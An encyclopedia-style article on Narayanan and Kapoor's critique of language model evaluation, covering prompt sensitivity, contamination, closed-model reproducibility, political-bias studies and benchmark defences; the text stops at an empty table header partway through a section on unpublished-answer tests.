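# Narayanan and Kapoor's critique of language model evaluation ("Evaluating LLMs is a minefield")

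## The 2023 talk and the problem of testing closed models

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the talk "Evaluating LLMs is a minefield" in the autumn of 2023. Large language models (LLMs), which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, learn from a very large body of text to predict and produce text. An LLM evaluation is any test used to support a claim about what a model can do or how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the usual tests worked badly, especially for questions about the effects of chatbots on society, and that there was no quick fix.

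Narayanan is a professor of computer science, and Kapoor was then a doctoral student at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, and a book under the older title. According to AI Snake Oil's *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, the post that accompanied the slides, they first gave the talk at a launch event for Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university research initiative. The launch, on 26 September 2023, was an afternoon of short talks by more than a dozen faculty members, according to Princeton University's *AI@Princeton* (2023). The slides are dated 4 October, probably the date of the public version. Fuller-Wright (2023) reported in *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models* that the initiative would pay for research staff and one of the biggest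 computer clusters in academia. This suited the talk, which ended with a case for keeping AI expertise in public hands.

The slides by Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) condense six of their essays from the same year. They open with the popular claim that ChatGPT was getting worse and use it to introduce "three hard problems": prompt sensitivity, construct validity and contamination. They then discuss two more published claims about ChatGPT's politics and GPT-4's exam results. The talk then covers faulty methods in science that uses machine learning, models that only their owners can inspect, and policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for AI developers. The slides give little more than headlines, and most of the evidence is in the essays.

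### Making and testing a chatbot

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that developers make chatbots in two stages. The first, pre-training, is expensive and takes months for the largest models. It produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives, which they call "just a fancy autocomplete". Fine-tuning then turns the base model into a chatbot that converses and declines certain requests. Developers repeat this second stage regularly because it is much cheaper.

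On this account pre-training supplies a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do under some prompt, while fine-tuning heavily shapes its behaviour, meaning what it does under a given prompt. Imagine a model that converts miles to kilometres correctly when the user asks for the working, and wrongly when the user asks for the bare number. It has the capability in both cases and displays it in one. A later round of fine-tuning might reverse the pattern without adding or removing any skill. (The division was tidier in 2023 than it is now, since developers have come to put far more training into the later stage.)

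To test a model, someone writes prompts, collects the replies and scores them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the scores of different models can be compared. People usually want to infer something further from a score, and each of the three hard problems can make that inference unreliable.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's measured result caused by a change in how the tester asks the question. For example, a model might get 45 of 50 capital cities right when asked open-ended questions but only 35 when it has to pick a letter from a list, so neither score measures only its knowledge of capitals.

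Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. If a hospital gave a chatbot a spelling test on drug names and reported the score as a measure of its pharmacology knowledge, the test would have poor construct validity even if the hospital ran it carefully.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a teacher posts a history quiz online with the answers, and a developer later includes that page in a model's training data. The model could then get full marks on the quiz by applying knowledge of history or by reproducing memorized answers.

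The last of these grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier research. In ordinary machine learning, researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another. "Leakage" occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor had published a study of leakage in the journal *Patterns* and had drafted reporting standards called REFORMS with other researchers. They told their audience that systematic reviews in over a dozen fields had found large fractions of studies using machine learning to be faulty. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* treats leakage as roughly the same thing as contamination, and calls it more of an open research problem than a bug with an easy fix. Leakage is even harder to detect in an LLM, because a scientist who queries GPT-4 has never seen OpenAI's training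 data and so cannot compare it with the test data, as someone who trains a small model can.

One team had trained a model to predict which psychology papers would replicate. In their slides, Narayanan and Kapoor cited two published replies to that work in support of the view that such models respond to the style of a text rather than its scientific content. They concluded that nobody should use LLMs to judge grant proposals.

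Narayanan and Kapoor limit their thesis in a way that readers of the title could easily miss. In their AI Snake Oil post on the talk, they describe the difficulties as "somewhat distinct" from those of people who build LLMs or compare them in order to adopt one. They add that those problems are better understood and that frameworks such as HELM handle them better. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), by Percy Liang and others, scores models on several measures, including accuracy, toxicity and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The limit makes sense because a firm can still choose between two models using a test that inflates both scores equally, but a regulator can't use that test to find out whether chatbots mislead patients. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that comparisons between models are also meaningless if developers have trained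 on the benchmark's questions. HELM's makers had asked OpenAI to keep their test sets out of its training data, but someone else could still have posted a copy elsewhere.

### The withdrawal of Codex

All of these faults are easier to find when a second team can repeat the test. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing code, three days later. Codex was a closed model, meaning outsiders could query it through OpenAI's service but could not download or inspect it. For their AI Snake Oil article *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Narayanan and Kapoor searched computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv and found 96 abstracts that mentioned Codex. They thought this was an undercount because the search missed drafts and papers published elsewhere. The figure is a rough gauge of how many research teams used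 Codex, since researchers can mention a model in an abstract without having run it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, replied in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) that Codex had only ever been a free test version with tight limits on use. After the protests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting the model for researchers. Kilpatrick had a point about what users of a free trial may expect, but that didn't solve the problem for papers already published. Researchers had to fill in a form and let the company decide whether to give them access, and AI Snake Oil complained that it was unclear who counted as a researcher, how long approval took or when access would end. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists one of the Codex models a second time, among those due to close on 4 January 2024, which suggests that it stayed available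 for about nine more months.

Checking a published result requires the original model, even if a newer one is available. Suppose a team reports that Codex solves 70% of a set of programming exercises. After OpenAI shuts Codex down, a second team runs the same exercises on GPT-3.5, the replacement OpenAI recommended, and gets 50%. The first team may have made a mistake, or GPT-3.5 may be worse at these exercises or need differently worded prompts. Only a run on the original Codex could distinguish between these explanations. Even a matching score would not clearly confirm the first result, because GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the exercises after the first team published them.

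OpenAI kept updating its newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and made snapshots (dated, unchanging versions) available for only three months. Narayanan and Kapoor called the prospects for reproducible research on these models "dim-to-nonexistent".

Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic about how long model snapshots would remain available. OpenAI kept its 2023 snapshots far longer than three months, according to the shutdown dates in its records. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the equivalent dates for its Claude models.

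| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

The first GPT-4 snapshot was available for a long time, but from 10 January 2024 OpenAI served it only to existing users. Laboratories that had never used it, the kind of outsiders wanted for a replication, therefore had about ten months to start using it.

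Neither company promises a fixed lifetime for its models. OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, though it also names an earliest retirement date for most current models (9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2). It concedes that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Outsiders cannot rerun tests on archived weights, but keeping them makes it possible to restore access later. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users and, on request, to programmers. In *An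 update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it does not commit to doing the same for other models.

Fourteen or 16 months is short compared with the time it takes to do a study and publish it. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a model to search some 61,000 abstracts for LLMs that researchers had applied to a biomedical task. Of 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models, 77.7% were of commercial closed models. About 42% involved a model that its owner had already retired when the paper came out or would retire within two years of publication. For models with a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

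The 42% is already too low because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date. In October 2026, OpenAI set 14 January 2027 as the retirement date for the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, including the one Wolfrath and colleagues used to read the abstracts. A reader who doubts one of the biomedical findings will often have no way to check it, although the retirements don't make the findings false.

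### Open models and reports on real use

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed solving the Codex problem by using open models, which researchers can download and keep. They named BLOOM, a public model of the time, and acknowledged that the decision to release a model involves much besides reproducibility. Later work has mostly strengthened this part of their case. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, find closed models in their present form generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour, and give reasons beyond retirement. A chat window connects the user to a product that surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a web search, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced a result. The product also returns only text. To test whether a model treats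 leaves as a more plausible stuffing for a makeshift pillow than water, a researcher would compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words, which closed services do not generally reveal.

Michaelov and colleagues allow exceptions. A single success by a closed model shows that some system can do the task, and a mathematical proof is valid if its steps are, whatever produced it. The reproducibility argument therefore applies most strongly to rates and rankings ("solves 70%", "beats its rival") and much less to claims that a task is possible at all. Many developers who release a model's weights keep its training data private, which leaves contamination as hard to rule out as it is for a closed model. For software engineering research, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, propose as a compromise that a study of a closed model should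 include at least one open model as a baseline.

Another exception concerns the questions Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. Michaelov and colleagues say that anyone studying the effect of chatbots on the public should generally study the products the public uses, many of which are closed. Results from an open substitute would be repeatable but would describe a different system. Even unlimited access to the actual product would not be enough, because its effects depend on what people ask. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that outside researchers cannot see real conversations and so cannot know which prompts would reveal anything about political influence. In the slides, they go further and hypothesize that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of a population of users. If that is right, no set of test questions can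 measure the bias, and someone has to observe actual use.

They therefore also argue, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that companies should publish transparency reports, as social media platforms do. For each category of harmful output, a company would report how it defines and detects the harm, how often the harm occurred, what countermeasures it uses, and how well they work. The categories would cover users who set out to harm others, users who rely on wrong medical, legal or financial advice, and harmful material that nobody requested, such as a false accusation against a real person. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible because estimating how often a harm occurs takes only a small sample of conversations. Software could flag the ones about medicine, for example, and an expert would judge whether the advice was wrong.

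Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist reporting on how people use their models, because experts are costly, bad figures would be embarrassing and usage data is commercially valuable. They wanted lawmakers to compel any company that refused. Reports cannot cover open models that people run on their own machines, so the duty would fall on the services that host such models for others. The draft of the European Union's AI Act then under debate contained about a dozen transparency measures for the underlying models, but by their reading none dealt with use. In the slides, they also propose that researchers build their own collections of real conversations, which would not require any company's consent.

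## Three published results that Narayanan and Kapoor re-examined

Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own tests of all three published claims that they discussed in the talk.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By July 2023 many regular users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the users' suspicion. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks. In the most quoted task, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

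AI Snake Oil pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Suppose a model cannot distinguish primes from composites (numbers with smaller factors) and answers "prime" with probability p for every number. It scores p on primes and 1 − p on composites, so on a set with equal numbers of each it scores ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 50% for any p. On the 500 primes, such a model would match GPT-4's two scores if p were 0.976 in March and 0.024 in June, despite being unable to identify primes in either month.

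Narayanan and Kapoor therefore gave the models 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not tell from the last digit that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were guessing and that fine-tuning had changed the guess.

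They also objected to the programming task. Chen and colleagues had submitted each reply, unedited, to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. The share of GPT-4's replies that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June model wrapped its code in the marks that chat programs use to display code, which made the judge reject it. The prompt had asked for only the code, so the June model did not follow the instruction, but it may have been no worse at programming.

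Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They added 500 composites to the prime test and also scored the code with the extra text removed. GPT-4's results now looked like this:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (original test) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
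| Code as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% |

The programming result reversed, while the prime result shrank but at least partly held up. The June model's 51.1% accuracy is about what guessing would produce, but the March model's 84% is far too high for guessing, which would rarely land more than three or four percentage points from 50% on 1,000 questions. So under the same prompt, the March model could tell some composites from primes and the June model could not.

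It is unclear how much arithmetic the March model was doing. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about 95% of the composites in this range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such numbers. Two-thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5, so someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. That doesn't prove the model used such a rule, but its score is no evidence that it did anything harder. A sample reply in the revised paper also casts doubt on the model's arithmetic. Asked about 4,323, the March model worked through the possible divisors but declared the number prime, writing that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" when in fact it divides exactly.

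Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that the March model mostly pretended to check divisors. For 19,997, it listed the primes up to 139 and simply wrote that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues asked again and printed a longer reply with a quotient for every divisor, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had said would be clear evidence of reasoning. But some of the quotients are wrong. For example, the model wrote that 19,997 divided by 31 is 645.39, when it is about 645.06.

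Most of the decline came from the June model's failure to follow the instruction to think step by step. It usually replied with just "No". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the decline was 8.6 points instead of 32.9. The effect is clearer in a second task in the revised paper, which asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose from 27% to 32% without it.

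This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model's behaviour had changed and that nobody had shown a loss of capability. Nobody had shown that the capability was intact either, which would have required a prompt that brought the June model back up to March's scores. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the decline to worse instruction following and built a new test to measure it. Part of that test repeats the old fault. GPT-4's success rate at answering "yes or no" in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June model, which did use the brackets, also used a capital letter.

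A capital letter can still break a program that expects a lower-case one. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users, particularly those who build products on a model, as much as a loss of capability can. They rejected only the popular reading of the paper, that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose. Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not suggest this.

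### ChatGPT's politics

Chen and colleagues also put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the two versions of GPT-4. The March version answered 97.6% of them, but the June version answered only 22.1% and often replied that it had no personal opinions. Anyone studying the politics of these models in 2023 therefore had to be careful about which model they tested and how they asked.

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tested ChatGPT with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers had ChatGPT answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and did this 100 times with the statements in random order. ChatGPT's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its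 "Democrat" answers and −0.12 with its "Republican" ones. The researchers called this robust evidence of a systematic bias towards the Democrats, and found similar leanings towards Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK.

"More Human than Human: Measuring ChatGPT Political Bias" tested text-davinci-003, an older model in the GPT-3.5 series, instead of ChatGPT. Its online appendix defends the choice by citing OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was based on that series. For their AI Snake Oil article, Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT itself for its opinion on the paper's 62 statements. With GPT-4, it refused in 52 cases (84%) and answered directly in five. With GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, it refused in 33 cases (53%) and answered directly in 24. Narayanan and Kapoor think chatbots should never express personal opinions, so they didn't consider these results fully satisfactory.

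The prompt made a large difference. When Narayanan and Kapoor told ChatGPT to choose from a list of options, both versions gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The study's prompt was even stricter. It required a row for each statement containing the statement, the model's choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, and the model never refused.

Colin Fraser, who posted his own tests on Twitter, found a worse problem with those rows. According to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, Fraser also got the liberal result from ChatGPT, which weakens the complaint about the wrong model. But this happened only when the prompt mentioned the Democrat first. With the Republican first, ChatGPT mostly agreed with the Republican. It agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time. Perhaps the model tended to copy its own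 choice into the next column.

Repeating the quiz 100 times could not have revealed this, because averaging only removes errors that vary from run to run. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements each time, but their printed prompt always puts the Democrat before the Republican. An error caused by that order would push every run in the same direction and remain in the average. They also ran a check with non-political statements, on which the model's own answers agreed strongly with both parties. That is reassuring about the party labels, but it does not test the order of the parties on political statements.

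Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI raised a related objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*. The study compared ChatGPT's usual answers with the answers it gave while playing a part, so a model that plays Republicans badly could look biased when it isn't. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath added that the Political Compass is a popular quiz, not a validated research tool. Motoki and colleagues had anticipated this criticism and argued that it mattered little because they compared answers to the same question and did not rely on the quiz's scoring.

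#### Whether a chatbot has opinions

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection concerns construct validity. A pollster assumes that a voter's attitude to the death penalty existed before the interview and will outlast it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "opinion" has no clear definition for a chatbot and that there is no reliable way to elicit one. They distinguish the opinions a chatbot expresses from the associations it picks up in training, such as linking certain jobs with men, and from the slant of its replies in ordinary use. Political scientists have a similar difficulty with "bias", which implies a neutral point that nobody has defined.

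Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) later tried to supply a definition in *Only a Little to the Left*, starting from the idea in political science that an ideology is a stable set of connected ideas. For each side of politics, they take the share of that side's statements a model agrees with and subtract the share it disagrees with. They then subtract the left figure from the right figure and halve the result, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement gets 1 for each side and a final score of 0, so they don't mistake it for a partisan one.

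Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models with three versions of each statement, including a reversed one, and ten ways of asking for a response. The wording could change the verdict. Llama 2 7B, a base model, was moderately left when prompted with "Give your opinion" and far right when prompted with "Please respond". Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were more consistent and leaned left under most wordings. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because their software could not classify them confidently. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier study for a similar step, which can remove refusals and make a model look more opinionated than it is.

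*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) addresses order effects by rearranging the answer options, so that a model that ignores the content scores near the centre. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian, though the paper does not claim this proves that every model has a stable preference. These studies suggest that the 2023 headline was roughly right about the direction of the lean, but that the study behind it was poor evidence. The size of the lean depends heavily on which test is used.

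The design of the original researchers' next study addresses several of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints, though the study does not answer them directly. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer survey questions as an average American would, then compared its answers with those of real Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center. GPT-4's answers followed those of left-wing Americans more closely than the real average did, with regression coefficients of 0.75 and 0.45 respectively. But there were only 19 questions, and the standard errors (0.16 and 0.07) are large enough that the gap could be partly chance. The test also measures how well GPT-4 guesses public opinion, which is different from holding a view. The researchers conceded that people do not normally give chatbots questionnaires,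 so they also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on political themes. Most of these were closer to the versions it wrote from a left-wing perspective, but on some themes, such as US military supremacy, they were closer to the right-wing versions.

### The Washington Post's test of 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 80% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so half the time. According to *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's reprint of the Post's article, Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers, and Anthropic said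 the tests did not reflect how most people use its product.

The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A blogger re-ran the test on two of the models, first with the Post's instructions, which gave similar results, and then with fewer restrictions. The share of left-only answers fell at each step:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
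|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows show prompt sensitivity, since the questions stayed the same. The last row shows the effect of the blogger removing some questions. One of these asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably say no. The blogger kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party favoured the answer assigned to it. This is a reasonable way to improve the test's construct validity, but it also removes many of the answers that produced the headline. Judging from the percentages, about 36 of the 55 GPT-5.5 answers removed at this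 step were left-only.

The blogger is not neutral, and argues that the Post's report supported a false narrative of President Trump's about AI companies. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did most of the scoring, though the blogger checked 30 answers by hand and agreed with the scores for all of them. Some of the re-run's results go against the blogger's main argument. On a stricter measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions still showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Gemini also gave both sides in 93% of cases under the same 30-word limit. The limit therefore did not make balance impossible, which weakens the argument that the prompt alone was to blame.

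### GPT-4's exam results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed little about how it had built the model but reported many exam results, including a score around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions. Their best evidence came from Codeforces, a programming contest site that dates its problems. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The engineer Horace He had found that the model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent easy ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

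Old and new Codeforces problems might differ in difficulty or style, so Narayanan and Kapoor looked at problems from different times in 2021. As they reported in AI Snake Oil, GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and none published after 12 September. Difficulty is unlikely to have changed so abruptly just as the training data ended. GPT-4 also linked to the right contest when given only a problem's title, although it had no internet access. OpenAI's own Codeforces score remains credible because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. But the findings show that the model could memorise test questions, which made the other exam results suspect.

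OpenAI had checked for contamination by removing spaces and symbols from each exam question and picking three random strings of 50 characters. If any of the three appeared in the training data, it discarded the question and recalculated the score. AI Snake Oil called the method brittle because it would miss a question with different names and numbers. That is true if the changes are frequent. If someone altered one character near the middle of a 300-character question, the check would still catch the copy about 99% of the time, because it needs only one of the three strings to avoid the change. If there were a change every 40 characters, the check would always fail, because no string of 50 could avoid them all. It would also miss a full paraphrase.

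Software that compares texts by meaning would find more matches, but someone would have to set the threshold for too much similarity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the right threshold depends on the exam's purpose. If the exam is meant to predict performance at work, any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's job, so training on any past exams could make a model look more useful than it is.

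Narayanan and Kapoor also reported evidence against their suspicion. OpenAI probably did not use a public bar exam paper, since it had help from the legal technology company Casetext and from Stanford. Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on medical licensing questions behind a paywall, where memorisation was less likely, and had acknowledged the gap between exams and clinical work. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) failed a business school question after she changed some details. A reader replied that GPT-4 got Mitchell's version right every time in a brief trial.

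Contamination is therefore a weak objection to the best-known result, GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam. The problem with that percentile is that it came from comparing GPT-4 with candidates in a February sitting, many of whom had failed in July. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then at MIT, estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall among July candidates, and at about the 48th on the essays. Among people who had passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. All these comparisons used the same GPT-4 score, which was comfortably above the passing mark.

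Even a new exam with the right comparison group would leave open whether the exam is a valid test of a language model. Employers can learn something about a human candidate from a bar exam because people who can answer the questions usually have other skills that lawyers need. The linguist Emily Bender had argued that such tests lack construct validity for machines. AI Snake Oil explains that a language model has seen so many similar questions that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs, and may then do badly on a new law or an unfamiliar technology. The bar exam also tests subject knowledge more than practical skill, which suits a model trained on large amounts of text. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that shallow reasoning is enough for some jobs. They wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their work, and pointed to early studies of programmers using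 GitHub Copilot and writers using ChatGPT.

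## The case for benchmarks, and how far the faults can be cured

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a book on benchmarks, offers their fullest defence while accepting nearly every charge against them. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual complaints that researchers tune their models to the test and exploit quirks in the data, and that the results often fail to transfer to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes. He also co-wrote *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), which observed that people create datasets without any clear theoretical framework. The complaints are older than chatbots. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sorted 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 into 22 recurring concerns, including contamination and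 construct validity.

Hardt defends benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, because those who test against it repeatedly will end up fitting their models to its chance patterns. Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, yet the field advanced. A neural network's win on the photo benchmark ImageNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who predicted protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research.

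### Rankings and equal preparation

That record proves little by itself, since the field might have moved as fast with better tests. Hardt has stronger evidence about rankings. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet holds on many other datasets. One team built ImageNot, a set of noisy web data the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The scores themselves changed, even between similar datasets. Two models that score 90% and 80% on one test might score 70% and 65% on another, so a buyer can tell which model is better but not how well either will do on other data.

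This answers less of Narayanan and Kapoor's case than it seems to, because they were criticizing claims about a single model, such as GPT-4's bar exam percentile. They set aside the choice between models, which they considered better understood. Claims about a single model depend on its absolute score, so Hardt's evidence that absolute scores don't replicate supports their criticism.

Even rankings are less reliable for LLMs, because each developer chooses its own training data and seldom discloses it, whereas the older image models all trained on the same data. Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who prepared for the exam and a better student who didn't.

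Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much preparation matters. Training on the test task means practising the same kind of task, without necessarily seeing any of the benchmark's own questions. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a set of some 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Then they fitted this equation:

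A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is the computation used in pre-training. Below the threshold c, more computation does not lift a model above guessing, and above it accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The last term is noise. The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

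The researchers next gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was too small to distinguish from zero. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

Memorised test questions could also have produced the original lead, so the researchers varied the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally check which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead on them in that format, but had a large one when the researchers listed the options as in MMLU. The lead on MMLU disappeared when they removed the list. Newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily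 know more.

Equal preparation needs suitable practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one small model's accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the practice set. Their alternative uses the test's own questions and only one answer. The model first trains on the question with that answer. It then answers the other questions repeatedly, and further training rewards it for matching its own most common answer. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model led the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards, nearly all of that lead was gone, though one version, trained on the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead.

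Both methods require access that owners of closed models may not give. Practice on similar problems also would not cancel the advantage of a developer who had trained a model on the actual answers. The usefulness of the adjusted score also depends on its purpose. A firm that plans to train a base model further wants to know its potential, but a patient uses the chatbot as it is, with whatever preparation it has had.

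Narayanan and Kapoor may have been too generous about comparisons. LLM benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt warns that adding weak models can then change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two more models come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model's scores have changed.

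### Testing on problems with no published answer

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that only fresh or private questions could rule out contamination. Checks have improved since the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4's exams. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This kind of check can catch paraphrases, but it can't cover an underlying model's earlier training data unless someone discloses that too.

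Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, took the safer approach of asking physicists for 50 research calculations whose answers nobody had published. Most adapt a calculation from a recent paper to a new case, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each answer is a number, or a series of numbers, that a model could not easily guess. The models worked as agents, able to use tools such as a code editor over many steps. They tried the problems once with web access and once without.

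| Model | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
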